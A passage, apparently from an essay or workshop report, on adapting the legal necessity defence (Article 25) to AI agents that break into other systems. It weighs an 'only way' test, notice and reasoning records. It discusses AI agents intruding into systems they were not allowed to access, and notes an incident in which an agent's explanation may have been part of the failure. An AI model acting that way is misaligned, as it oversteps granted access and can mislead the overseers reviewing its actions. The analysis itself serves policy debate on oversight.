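The "only way" test carries over best, because a reviewer can check the record to see whether the agent first tried blocking the traffic or calling the engineer. The condition against seriously impairing the other party's interests is the hardest to transfer, because the relevant facts are usually inside the system the agent would break into. A strict ban on acting without those facts would rule out nearly every break-in.

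A rule for AI agents could also be stricter about notice than Article 25. An agent can alert the hospital and the booking company within seconds and attach its evidence, so there is little reason to excuse it from giving notice. The workshop participants considered ways to record an agent's reasoning so that people could contest its decisions. In light of the Mythos 5 incident, such a record should include the original evidence as well as the agent's explanation, because the explanation may be part of the failure.
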